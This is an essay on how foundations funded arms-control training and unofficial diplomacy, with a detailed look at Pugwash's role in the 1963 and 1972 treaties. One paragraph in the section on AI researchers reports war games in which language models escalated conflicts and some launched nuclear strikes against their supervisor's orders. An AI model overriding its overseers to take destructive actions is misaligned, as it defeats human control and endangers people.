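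Cornell's experience shows that an endowment can be less permanent than it looks. In 1978 Ford offered $500,000 if the university added $250,000 and paid its Peace Studies Program $30,000 a year, rising with the university's budget. People in the programme say that Cornell never made the annual payments. In 1983 a Cornell vice president admitted in a memo that the university might be "delinquent" on a related promise to raise more endowment, but later appeals to administrators failed. A donor who wants a centre to continue after the donor loses interest in the subject needs someone who will still be checking 20 years later that the university is keeping its promises.

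From the mid-1980s the MacArthur Foundation funded a wider range of recipients. Its first programme director, Ruth Adams, gave $133 million over seven years to 655 recipients, including anthropologists and sociologists as well as physicists. Cornell received almost $4.5 million in five grants between 1994 and 2013, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Cornell University, Judith Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies*.

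In 2002 MacArthur began paying for university posts for scientists who would work on security policy, provided that the universities kept the posts going afterwards. Cornell created a new post, but many other universities used the money for posts they already had. Those grants probably made little difference, unless they changed what the professors taught.

### From a funded post to an official one

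Gary Samore has made grants at the MacArthur Foundation, worked at think tanks that depend on grants, and served as President Obama's White House coordinator for arms control. His *Making a Difference* describes an American "circulation of elites", in which each new administration brings in experts from universities and think tanks, and many of the officials they replace move the other way. Foundations help pay these former officials' salaries while they wait to return to government. Few other countries have a similar system.

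His main example is Obama's policy on nuclear weapons. During the 2008 campaign, a group led by Ivo Daalder of the Brookings Institution and Brooke Anderson of NTI wrote detailed proposals, which became the basis for the speech Obama gave in Prague in April 2009. Daalder then became ambassador to NATO and Anderson an ambassador to the UN. Laura Holgate moved from NTI to the White House to work on nuclear security. Rose Gottemoeller moved from the Carnegie Endowment to the State Department and led the negotiation of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010.

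Bonnie Jenkins did research at Harvard with support from the MacArthur Foundation before becoming undersecretary of state for arms control, according to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. The Stanton Foundation, created by a former president of the broadcaster CBS, has funded nuclear security fellows at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and several think tanks.

Jenkins's career is weaker evidence than the Prague speech, because foundations name the fellows who did well, and someone capable of becoming an undersecretary might have done so without the grant. Samore can at least point to proposals that people wrote outside government and then tried to carry out inside it.

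Even so, much of what they wanted did not happen. The speech left out a proposal to give leaders more warning and more time to decide, because both the American and Russian militaries disliked it. Russia refused to include short-range weapons in the new treaty. Once the administration began to negotiate, outside experts had less influence because they lacked classified information and did not know what foreign governments were saying that week. Samore found that the most useful outsiders on Iran were people who knew its politics and culture, not those who offered detailed negotiating positions.

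While working at a London think tank, he also met Iranian officials and visited Iran, which he could not have done as an American official. He says this prepared him for his White House job and made him more sceptical about a negotiated solution. In June 2013 he wrote that there was no way to stop Iran's nuclear programme unless the regime changed. Iran signed an interim deal five months later and a full one in 2015, so experience of the other side, though worth having, does not always lead to good predictions.

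### Training China's specialists

China's arms-control specialists came largely from its nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019), the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky went to Beijing in 1988 to propose regular talks. He chaired a foundation-supported committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, and China had no equivalent. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the Chinese weapons programme, got permission from the Central Military Commission to begin, and in 1991 the Chinese set up their own group, whose members all worked for the government. Zhu declined to ask foreign foundations to pay for Chinese arms-control research.

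Foundations helped younger Chinese scientists to study abroad, meet foreign colleagues and start teaching when they came home, but they cannot claim to have created the field in China.

An annual summer school provided some of these contacts. It grew out of a conversation between two physicists, Frank von Hippel of the United States and Roald Sagdeev of the Soviet Union, about the shortage of young Russian specialists. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs* (2014), the first one lasted ten days in Moscow in 1989 and included a few Chinese participants. At the next one, everyone had to present their own research instead of listening to lectures by senior people. Fudan University in Shanghai hosted the event in 1992. Most of the Chinese researchers at the 1996 event in Beijing had not known that others in their country were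 working on similar problems.

*International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs* (Loranger, 2004) describes the symposium's 2003 meeting in Moscow, which drew people from eleven countries, including Iran and Pakistan. The symposium has had more than 500 participants. ISODARCO, an Italian summer school on disarmament, also held seminars in Beijing. The Chinese participants in the first Beijing seminar came from the foreign ministry, two military academies and a nuclear institute, so this kind of teaching could reach people fairly close to government.

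The Union of Concerned Scientists says the symposium led to China's first university programme on arms control. This probably means Fudan's, though Princeton is another obvious influence on its founder, Shen Dingli. He went there to study arms control in 1989, the year he finished his physics doctorate, according to ChinaFile. Fudan University's *SHEN Dingli* calls his programme the first in China outside government and lists graduate courses on nonproliferation and on technology and national security. MacArthur gave the programme five grants in the 1990s.

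Li Bin, the nuclear scholar who explained why China's missile force avoided talks with the Pentagon, worked in laboratories, negotiations and universities. Nautilus Institute's *Li Bin* (2001) says he joined a technical group supporting China's nuclear test ban negotiators after finishing his doctorate in 1993. A MacArthur-funded fellowship then took him to MIT and Princeton for two years. In July 1996 he went to Geneva as a technical adviser for the last round of negotiations. The fellowship probably did not get him that job, since he was already working for the negotiators before it began. It may have improved his advice, because he spent a year on international relations, which a weapons laboratory was unlikely to teach him.

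The fellowship probably made more difference to what he did next. He left the laboratories in 1999, ran an independent institute with money from Ploughshares, and in 2001 started an arms-control programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *The Arms Control Program at the Institute of International Studies, Tsinghua University* (2002) describes a programme with three resident members, three part-time researchers and four graduate students, which taught scientists and social scientists together.

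*MacArthur Awards More Than $1 Million* (MacArthur Foundation, 2005) lists seven grants to Chinese institutions in 2005. One gave $100,000 for a study of nuclear trafficking to CFISS, which helped run the Shanghai talks 19 years later. The Ford Foundation funded more practical training in 2007. Its grant, described in *China Arms Control and Disarmament Association* (Ford Foundation), was meant to teach Chinese companies which products they could not freely export because of their use in weapons of mass destruction.

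The table shows the main grants for teaching and exchange.

| Date | Donor and recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1999 | MacArthur Foundation to Fudan University | Running the arms-control programme, training and contacts abroad | $250,250 |
| 2001 | MacArthur Foundation, apparently to Tsinghua University | Arms-control research and training | $50,000 |
| 2005 | MacArthur Foundation to Tsinghua University | Courses, exchanges and seminars for students and officials | $250,000 |
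| 2005 | MacArthur Foundation to Peking University | Teaching posts for scientists, workshops and stipends | $150,000 |
| 2005 | MacArthur Foundation to a nuclear weapons laboratory's physics institute | Conferences and workshops with foreign scientists | $200,000 |
| 2007 | Ford Foundation to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | Training companies in export controls | $360,000 |

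These grants add up to less than $1.3 million, about half of what donors gave the Carnegie Endowment for a single project in 2024. They seem to have achieved a lot for their size. Kulacki (2014) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today* that Chinese scientists who benefited from modest American grants in the 1990s rose through the laboratories and then used their own funds to train others. Most of China's leading international relations programmes came to offer courses on arms control. Chinese and American experts were also working on ways to track nuclear warheads without revealing their design, which a future treaty might need.

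Kulacki works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has a stake in this story. His article also contains evidence against it. He reported that Chinese strategists seemed content with an arsenal much smaller than America's, and he treated claims to the contrary as rumours, but China has since been expanding its arsenal. Policy may have changed after he wrote, or the specialists may not have known the plans or been able to discuss them. In each case, two decades of training did not give the specialists enough influence to stop the build-up, or give their American friends much warning of it.

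People who learn the same strategic concepts may still have different aims. A Chinese strategist who has read Schelling, for example, can use his ideas to argue for more warheads or for fewer. *The Ford Foundation and the Development of International Relations in China* argues that Ford's support for the academic study of international relations drew Chinese scholars into an American-led order and also encouraged some to challenge it from within.

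### What thirty experts cost

Suppose a foundation spends $1 million a year for ten years to fund 20 new fellows annually. If 15% of the 200 fellows are still in the field 15 years after their fellowships, the foundation has produced 30 experts for $10 million, or about $333,000 each.

If the programme began in 2027, the first class would reach the 15-year mark in 2042 and supply three of the 30 experts. The last class would reach it in 2051.

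The cost depends heavily on how many people stay and how many would have stayed without the money. All the figures here are invented, although 20 fellows a year is close to the average at Harvard's centre.

| Fellows still in the field | Experts | Cost of each | Cost if half would have stayed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 15% | 30 | $333,000 | $667,000 |
| 30% | 60 | $167,000 | $333,000 |
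| 50% | 100 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The same $10 million would pay for 50 dialogue sessions at $200,000 each. A donor who expects a crisis over AI within five years should probably prefer the dialogues, or mid-career fellowships for people who could soon take official jobs. A donor who thinks nuclear-armed states will need managing for the rest of the century has more reason to pay for doctorates.

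The table also slightly understates the value of fellows who leave. A former fellow who works for an AI company or a congressional committee may know whom to call when something goes wrong. Most of the 30 who stay will never hold a position with decision-making authority.

### What programmes measure

The best recent evidence comes from the 13 organisations that MacArthur paid, in its final round of nuclear grants, to bring new people into the field. Evaluators counted 63 diversity and inclusion policies and practices at these organisations, 33 of them introduced during the grants. They also collected examples of people who finished a training programme and then spoke at an event, published an article or found a job in the field. They rated progress as "mixed", according to the MacArthur Foundation.

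These results matter to the people concerned, and placements are a sensible early sign. But the examples were anecdotes from the funded organisations, and an article or a job does not show whether a government made a different decision. The evaluation finished in 2024, within about three years of the first of these grants, so it was very unlikely to find such a change.

Programmes could measure retention much better by contacting former fellows every five years to ask what they do. This costs little, and it would be more informative if programmes also contacted the applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the two groups have similar careers, the fellowship probably added less than its list of distinguished alumni suggests.

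### Whose ideas the centres teach

Some critics think these centres train each generation to repeat the ideas of the last. Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher, who had organised a course and a book on eliminating nuclear weapons, later asked MacArthur for money to continue. They say its staff told them to change their subject from disarmament to "stability at low numbers". MacArthur's last recorded grant to Cornell, $370,000 in 2013, was for a project on stability as countries reduce their weapons.

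MacArthur later paid for research that questioned nuclear deterrence, the theory that the threat of retaliation prevents attack. It chose to base a new research network on the subject at Harvard's Managing the Atom project, to which it had already given about $20 million. The network may still produce original work, but critics understandably found the choice odd. The evaluators found that the same people had led the nuclear field for decades and that newcomers struggled to get established.

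The centres have not always taught people to agree with the government. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a boycott of President Reagan's missile defence programme, and by 1987 more than half the physicists in the top 20 American departments had pledged not to work on it. Donors also disagree with each other. Foundations set up by the libertarian businessmen Charles and David Koch gave about $25 million between 2015 and 2019 to university centres on international security, partly because they wanted the United States to fight fewer wars.

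Relying on rival donors also has drawbacks. Members of Cornell's institute refused to seek Koch money because they objected to how the family had earned it and feared it would come with political conditions. A director at Harvard's centre, which accepted some, argued that the money would otherwise go to less competent or less scrupulous scholars. Variety among donors probably helps the field as a whole, but it does not make any one centre more open-minded. A donor can do more to encourage open-mindedness by asking who chooses the fellows and whether the selectors ever pick someone they disagree with.

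### When the jobs disappear

Training people for jobs that then disappear is a poor use of money and unfair to the trainees. MacArthur's exit cost the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation alone $335,000 a year, enough to pay several junior researchers. Foundations also cut back sharply after the Cold War, when many of the people they had trained in the 1980s were in mid-career.

Government funding has been no more secure. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's Minerva programme, which had awarded universities up to $46.8 million a year for social science, and dismissed most of the staff of the US Institute of Peace. The administration also ended grants for the study of foreign languages and regions. If Samore is right about which experts help most in a negotiation, losing these grants may do the most harm to work on China.

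A physicist who leaves arms control for industry keeps her skills and can return in a crisis, although she will have weaker contacts and know less about current policy. A stronger argument for funding training is that some institutions later take over the cost. Chinese laboratories did so, if Kulacki is right, and Harvard's centre continued long after Ford's grants, with a new endowment in 1997. A foundation that starts a fellowship should probably set aside part of the budget for the fellows' first jobs, even if this means training fewer of them.

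### Bringing in AI researchers

It is hard to tell how many students took courses combining AI and nuclear policy in 2025 and 2026. The easiest recent grants to find on the two subjects pay for work other than teaching. For example, Founders Pledge's October 2026 grant to a Berkeley lab and the UN's disarmament research institute was for dialogues.

Arguments for joint training are easier to find. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control specialists are not ready for military AI and that AI researchers have to supply much of what is missing. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

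Verification is their best example. A Cold War treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Experts developed a detector that told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system will not do something dangerous. Researchers are trying to understand a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept, let alone a rival government.

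Fujimoto and Benz also cite war games in which language models played national leaders. In one experiment, all five models tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In another, with 12 newer models, some launched a nuclear strike against their supervisor's orders. The games were artificial and the models have since been replaced, so the results are weak evidence of how a military system would behave today. They are still good teaching material, since an AI researcher can explain how much the results depend on the instructions a model receives, and a former officer can say whether anyone would give a machine that role.

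The paper advises AI researchers to learn how arms-control experts think about agreements, strategic stability, verification and deterrence. Those topics would make up most of a syllabus. A course could add practical work on a case such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Students might write the first notice to Beijing using only the facts available on 14 July, and then write a correction dated 20 July.

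Fujimoto and Benz take several objections seriously. Openness about weapons can expose weaknesses, and some scholars think arms control does nothing about the interests that cause wars. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no formal verification system, partly because the same research has civilian and military uses, and AI may be harder to inspect. They reply that these obstacles make the danger more urgent, which may be true but does not make a solution more likely. Their suggestion of limiting the computing power used for military AI assumes a link between computing power and risk that they say still needs testing.

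AI researchers should also expect politics to affect their technical advice. In 1958 Herbert York, a physicist advising President Eisenhower, objected that he and his colleagues were not experts on arms control. Jerome Wiesner replied that nobody else was either. A year later Panofsky led the American side in technical talks with the Soviet Union on detecting nuclear tests in space. He found that whenever the scientists disagreed, each side's technical view matched its government's interests. He called trying to separate science from politics "essentially a failure". AI researchers at companies with military contracts will face similar pressure, so a joint course should probably teach this history along with the engineering.

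Recruiting students may be harder than writing the course. AI companies pay far more than fellowships do, so a donor may get more from funding short mid-career posts for researchers whose employers promise to take them back. A Chinese student would now find it much harder to follow Li Bin's path from a weapons laboratory to MIT and Princeton, and universities would also have to decide which parts of AI safety they could teach such a student. A summer school in a third country, limited to published research, might be the nearest practical substitute.

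## What the Pugwash conferences contributed to the treaties of 1963 and 1972

Supporters of unofficial diplomacy most often cite the example of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which have brought together scientists from rival states since 1957. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who helped found them. Admirers say the conferences helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

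British Pugwash (2025), the movement's British branch, says the conferences have been "widely credited" with laying the foundations for such treaties. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about the movement, call its impact on world politics "modest". The evidence of the conferences' influence is considerably better for 1972 than for 1963, but in both cases the two governments had other reasons to sign.

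### A meeting in Nova Scotia

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a statement warning that a nuclear war might end the human race and calling on scientists to meet and discuss how to prevent one. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before he died. Within days Cyrus Eaton, a businessman in Ohio, wrote offering to pay for the meeting anonymously if the scientists held it in Pugwash, the village in Nova Scotia where he was born. Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that the organisers did not take the offer very seriously, because India's prime minister had invited them to New Delhi. They cancelled that meeting after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising in late 1956, then asked Eaton whether he was still willing.

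Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in Pugwash in July 1957. About 70% were physicists, and several had helped to build the first atomic bombs. Paul Doty, who later founded Harvard's arms-control centre, attended, as did Ruth Adams, then an organiser's assistant and later the first director of MacArthur's security programme. The participants agreed on most of the agenda and set up a committee to arrange more conferences, although Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement.

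Eaton's money soon became a problem. Karnofsky (2019) explains why in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, which summarises research that his organisation, Open Philanthropy, had paid for. Eaton was friendly with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anticommunists a reason to attack the conferences. Although he had offered to give anonymously, he also liked publicity and wanted to speak at the meetings. The scientists eventually gave him up as a sponsor and struggled to replace him.

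The American branch of Pugwash operated on small sums. It thought it needed $50,000 in 1963, but in most years it had to manage on about half that. Its income for 1964 was $21,000, or about $170,000 in 2019 prices, which is less than the recent grant for a single US-China dialogue in Shanghai. It expected a $9,000 shortfall in 1965, until the Ford Foundation began giving substantial help. These figures exclude the costs of the London office and the other national branches.

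### How participants reached their leaders

Soviet scientists could attend only with their government's approval, and the government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. But the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not want its delegates to look less distinguished than the Westerners, so it sent some of its best people, including the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Igor Tamm and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. Rotblat says they spoke their minds and had influence with Soviet decision-makers.

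He also tells a story that gives some idea of their position. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the request because the congress was obviously a propaganda exercise, and the committee turned it down. Topchiev then took Rotblat aside and thanked him warmly. Topchiev was a Communist Party member and had done what his government wanted, but he knew the conferences would be useless if nobody in the West trusted them.

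The American participants could reach their government more easily, since several of them advised the White House. Jerome Wiesner, for example, attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

The organisers also had to decide what kind of meeting would influence governments. Rotblat and a colleague asked American and British scientists to choose between large public meetings, smaller ones at which scientists would clarify their own thinking, and still smaller ones on immediate political problems. Hardly anyone wanted the public meetings. According to Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996), even the private conferences were too big for some purposes. A proposal at the Moscow conference led to a separate, smaller Soviet-American study group on disarmament. The group, which Doty led on the American side until 1975, was very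 important in the history of the ABM treaty.

### The test ban and the sealed stations

By the late 1950s fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began to negotiate a ban. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside a country's borders, because the debris drifts. Underground tests were harder to identify, because seismometers record both explosions and earthquakes, and the Soviet Union had many earthquakes.

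An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, one mass of rock slides past another, so the first movement is a push in some places and a pull in others. A distant instrument may not detect this difference if the event is small. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts agreed on a network of about 170 staffed stations that they thought could be used to police a test ban. Data from American underground tests later that year suggested that small explosions would be harder to identify than the experts had assumed.

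The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the site of any suspicious tremor, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. By 1962 the two sides were arguing largely about how many visits a year each would accept.

In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet scientists suggested that each country install automatic seismic stations on its own territory to reduce the need for inspection visits. The instruments would sit in sealed boxes that nobody could tamper with undetected, and an international body would collect the records. Instruments close to an earthquake zone would give much clearer signals than those thousands of kilometres away, and no foreigner would have to live there to run them.

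Soviet leaders took up the idea within months. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to offer three such stations and two or three inspections a year. He believed that an American negotiator had privately said a few inspections would be enough, but the negotiator denied saying so. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten inspections and later came down to seven. They regarded the boxes as a useful addition to inspections but not a substitute, and the two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow.

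In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty included neither inspectors nor sealed seismic monitoring boxes, because neither was needed without a ban on underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union later carried out more tests underground than they had in the three banned environments.

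Karnofsky reports that people closely involved in the negotiations gave Pugwash direct credit. The two Americans usually mentioned are Wiesner and Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. Both were in a good position to know what had mattered in Washington. But Wiesner had also taken part in Pugwash, and people tend to think well of meetings they took part in.

The dates do not support the case that Pugwash led to the partial test ban of 1963. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban in August 1962, days before the scientists met in London, and President Eisenhower had suggested something similar in 1959. The partial ban therefore did not come from the sealed-box proposal, which was meant to make a complete ban possible. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*, a sympathetic history, describes the treaty as "hastily arranged" after the Cuban missile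 crisis, which frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into wanting an agreement.

Even so, a closed and suspicious government offered to put foreign-designed instruments on its own soil because its scientists had helped design the proposal. The scientists may also have kept the negotiations going over the winter and taught both sides a common technical language. These contributions are plausible but impossible to measure, and Kennedy and Khrushchev would probably have signed a partial ban without them.

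### Why missile defence can speed up an arms race

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor that destroys incoming nuclear missiles or their warheads. American scientists had two reasons for wanting to ban these interceptors, even though they protect people. Both are easier to understand with numbers.

Suppose country A has 1,000 warheads and believes it needs all of them to deter an attack by country B. B then builds 500 interceptors, each of which has an 80% chance of destroying one warhead. If A launched everything, B would stop 400 warheads and 600 would arrive. A could restore the threat by building 400 more warheads, since B would have no interceptors left to fire at them.

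But A does not know how well the interceptors work. A cautious planner will assume they never miss and build 500 more warheads, for a total of 1,500. If the interceptors work only half the time, B will stop 250 warheads and 1,250 will arrive, leaving B worse off than it was without a defence. A warhead may also cost less than an interceptor, particularly if one missile can carry several warheads, so B cannot easily win by building more interceptors.

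The other objection concerns a crisis. If B attacks first and destroys 80% of A's original 1,000 warheads, A has only 200 left to retaliate with, and B can fire two interceptors at each one. The chance that both miss is 20% × 20%, or 4%, so only about eight warheads arrive.

| What happens | Warheads A launches | Arrive if B has no defence | Arrive if B has 500 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks first | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
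| A retaliates after losing 80% of its warheads | 200 | 200 | 8 |

A defence that could not save B from a full attack might therefore protect it quite well from a weakened one. That might tempt B to strike first in a crisis, and A, knowing this, might launch before it lost its weapons. If both countries had defences, each would have both reasons to attack first.

The example oversimplifies the case. It assumes that each country plans for the worst, and that B would risk nuclear war relying on an untested system. It also ignores limited attacks and accidental launches, against which a small defence might be very useful. Even so, it explains why many people who worked on nuclear weapons came to see defences as dangerous.

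### How the argument developed in the United States

American experts had worked out most of this before they presented it to the Russians. Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, describes a network of physicists, economists and strategists across universities, RAND and the White House's advisory committees. He calls it an epistemic community, though he says it was really several factions with common opponents. Wiesner, for example, joined after working on a 1957 government study that convinced him nobody could protect the American population in a nuclear war.

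The network's ideas spread quickly. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control, and an enlarged edition sold all 20,000 copies printed, an extraordinary number for a specialised work. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, came to believe that each side's weapons provoked the other to build more. Opposition to missile defence was also strong among scientists generally. Herman Kahn, who supported it, complained that about 90% of the scientists who spoke in public on defence were against it.

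Adler argues that the US government then adopted the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiating with Moscow. He also credits the experts with helping to work out bargaining positions, ways to verify an agreement and the conditions for withdrawing from it. On his account, the theory began in the United States, and both superpowers came to share it only after the US government had adopted it.

American officials would have heard the case against missile defence from their own advisers even if no American had ever met a Soviet scientist. Pugwash was therefore largely unnecessary on the American side and could have made a difference only in Moscow.

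### How it reached Moscow

*Unarmed Forces*, by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, is the fullest account of the Soviet side. The historian Paul Rubinson considers it the "most groundbreaking work on Pugwash", according to the reference entry *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*.

At the Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, at the start of 1964, Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical. Soviet military planners still meant to strike first if they thought an American attack was coming, and they saw no reason to leave their own cities undefended. The Soviet Union was also building its own missile defence system, and displayed an interceptor in a parade that November.

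By the end of the year the head of the delegation had become much more sympathetic. Two American scientists who met him before and after this change thought informal meetings in between had changed his mind. Frank von Hippel, the physicist who later helped start the summer school for young arms-control researchers, says in Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* that Soviet scientists' change of position contributed to the 1972 treaty.

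The evidence for this step is fairly good, but the witnesses are Americans who had set out to persuade him and would naturally like to think they had succeeded. Few records survive of what Soviet scientists thought at the time.

Evangelista then has to link the scientists to the small group of men who made the decisions, including the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin. He shows that some scientists knew the leaders or sat on official bodies with them, and that others worked under senior scientists whom the leaders respected. Soviet leaders also took an interest in the meetings. In 1967 they noticed that a leading scientist in their Pugwash delegation supported limits on missile defence while a military official in it opposed them. That December, Soviet officials attended a session of the study group that Doty led. Evangelista thinks a KGB officer among the Soviet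 participants may also have reported to the leadership, which would have helped to spread the argument.

He found very little direct evidence that a scientist put the case to Brezhnev or Kosygin. This is not surprising in such a secretive system, but it leaves the most important point poorly documented.

The timing is compatible with slow persuasion. In June 1967 Kosygin met President Johnson in New Jersey and rejected the American argument, insisting that defensive weapons were moral. A year later his government agreed to talks on both offensive and defensive weapons. During that year, Soviet leaders had heard from their own scientists, from American officials and from engineers having trouble with the Soviet defensive system.

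Evangelista also points out that Soviet officials began to repeat the American argument in public and in private. They would probably have done so whether or not they believed it, because it was an easy way to tell Washington that they were ready to negotiate. Their repeating it shows that someone had explained the argument to them, but is little evidence that it convinced them.

Kubbig is more confident. He concludes that Pugwash and the study group together radically changed the Soviet leadership's position, though he gives much of the credit to the study group.

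### Six claims tested on the treaty

Rani Martin used this case to test six claims that people make for unofficial dialogues. She took most of her evidence from Evangelista, so her study is more a check on his reasoning than an independent source. Her supervisor had written a report on unofficial diplomacy for Founders Pledge.

| Claim about unofficial dialogues | Martin's verdict | Main reason |
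|---|---|---|
| Participants come up with new policy ideas | No positive evidence | The Americans brought the argument with them |
| Participants change their policy preferences | Strong positive evidence | The head of the Soviet delegation changed his mind |
| They would not have changed them otherwise | Weak positive evidence | Soviet scientists had few other chances to discuss the subject with Americans |
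| Participants pass their ideas on and change policy | Weak positive evidence | They had access to leaders, but few records of their advice exist |
| Governments share information and the two sides build trust | None for information; strong for relationships between scientists | Neither government used the conferences to reveal its plans |
| Participants advance solutions that both sides can accept | Weak positive evidence | The treaty improved relations but probably did little to slow the arms race |

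In this case one side taught and the other learned, which may surprise people who expect a dialogue to develop new ideas jointly. Americans and Russians did work together on the proposal for sealed seismic stations, but the governments did not use it.

Martin gives three reasons why the Soviet scientists probably would not have changed their minds without the meetings. The articles they could read in American journals argued against missile defence in terms of American interests, whereas in person the Americans could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union. The scientists had also come to trust each other, and the Americans could try again when their first attempt failed. However, some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash reached the same conclusion through their own reading and thinking. Evangelista considers them unusually independent. If he is right, the delegation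 might have changed its mind eventually, but perhaps too late for the negotiations.

She also finds that the scientists trusted each other, but she sees no sign that their trust made either government more confident that the other would keep its word.

### Other reasons why Moscow might have signed

Missile defence was extremely expensive. A system for the whole Soviet Union would have needed thousands of interceptors and a large network of radars, and the Americans could have overwhelmed it by adding warheads. Moscow could have saved the money by abandoning its own system without a treaty, so cost alone does not explain why it wanted one, though it does explain why a treaty that also stopped the American system would have been attractive.

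Soviet leaders may also have decided that the technology did not work. Their own projects had gone badly, and some internal assessments were pessimistic. If so, they gave up nothing by promising not to build it. Martin thinks this is about as likely as Evangelista's view that there was still real optimism in Moscow, and she considers the surviving evidence too limited to settle the matter. Technical doubt is the most serious alternative explanation because, if it is right, the leaders could have made that promise without believing anything about strategic stability.

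By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in numbers of long-range missiles, and a treaty between equals would confirm its new status. Adler lists parity among several Soviet motives, even though his own argument is about the influence of ideas. Soviet leaders also believed that the Americans had a strong technological lead, and saw that missiles with multiple warheads would soon make the competition harder. Any government in that position would want to stop its rival's superior defence, even without hearing physicists' arguments about crisis stability.

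In May 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, used a secret channel to break a deadlock in the official negotiations over whether to limit offensive and defensive weapons together. This explains how the two governments reached agreement, but not why the Soviet side wanted limits on defence. American officials could have made the strategic argument for those limits themselves during the negotiations, and Martin thinks they probably influenced Soviet leaders.

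These explanations are compatible with one another and with Pugwash having had some influence. A leader who doubts the cost and the technology still has to overrule the officers and designers who want to continue, and it helps if the country's most respected scientists say that continuing would also be dangerous. The strongest case for Pugwash is probably that it provided that support when the leaders were already looking for a reason to stop.

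### How large the effect was

Martin concludes that unofficial diplomacy can have "very large effects" on relations between great powers. One reader objected that her evidence supports a weaker claim, because she had written that the leaders were already strongly inclined to limit missile defence for other reasons and might well have agreed to it whatever the scientists said. To this reader, that suggested an agreement was more likely than not even without Pugwash, and the conferences merely improved the odds. The reader recommended replacing phrases such as "a good case" with probabilities.

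Another reader, who was writing a doctorate on arms-control agreements, asked Martin whether the meetings were necessary for the treaty or had only helped. She replied that they were not strictly necessary, and that their effect, if any, was to make the Soviet side propose extensive limits and want an agreement. She said bargaining might have produced the same treaty even if the Soviet side had been less keen, but she thought this quite unlikely, so she considered the contribution very significant. She also thought Pugwash had little or no influence on the offensive weapons agreement that the two countries signed at the same time.

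Martin's reply answers the question about necessity but does not fully meet the objection, as a rough calculation shows. She gives about a 50% chance that the scientists' advice was crucial to the Soviet decision. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they would not have given that advice without Pugwash and the meetings that grew out of it, and an 80% chance that there would have been no treaty if Moscow had been less keen. These two figures are guesses meant to match her words. The chance that the treaty depended on Pugwash is then 50% × 60% × 80%, or 24%.

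| Chance that the scientists' advice was crucial | Chance that they needed Pugwash to reach that view | Chance of no treaty if Moscow had been less keen | Chance that the treaty depended on Pugwash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 60% | 6% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| 75% | 80% | 90% | 54% |

On the middle estimate, the treaty would probably have happened anyway, so the reader's objection is correct. But a one-in-four chance of having made the difference to a treaty between superpowers is remarkable for an organisation whose American branch often ran on about $25,000 a year. Martin can reasonably call this effect large, provided nobody takes that to mean it was likely. Because she chose a famous success, the estimate doesn't show what a typical dialogue achieves.

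The importance of Pugwash's contribution to the 1972 treaty depends on what the treaty achieved. The treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, and from 1974 to one. Martin thinks its direct effect was small, because neither country had near-term plans for a defence that could stop a full attack, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing rapidly after 1972. She thinks the treaty was more valuable for improving relations and making later negotiations easier.

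The United States left the treaty in 2002. Acton (2021) argues in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the withdrawal fuelled a new arms race. If so, the treaty had been restraining weapons development by then, and Martin's estimate of its direct effect is too low. But Russia and China might have built new weapons anyway, for reasons that had little to do with American interceptors.

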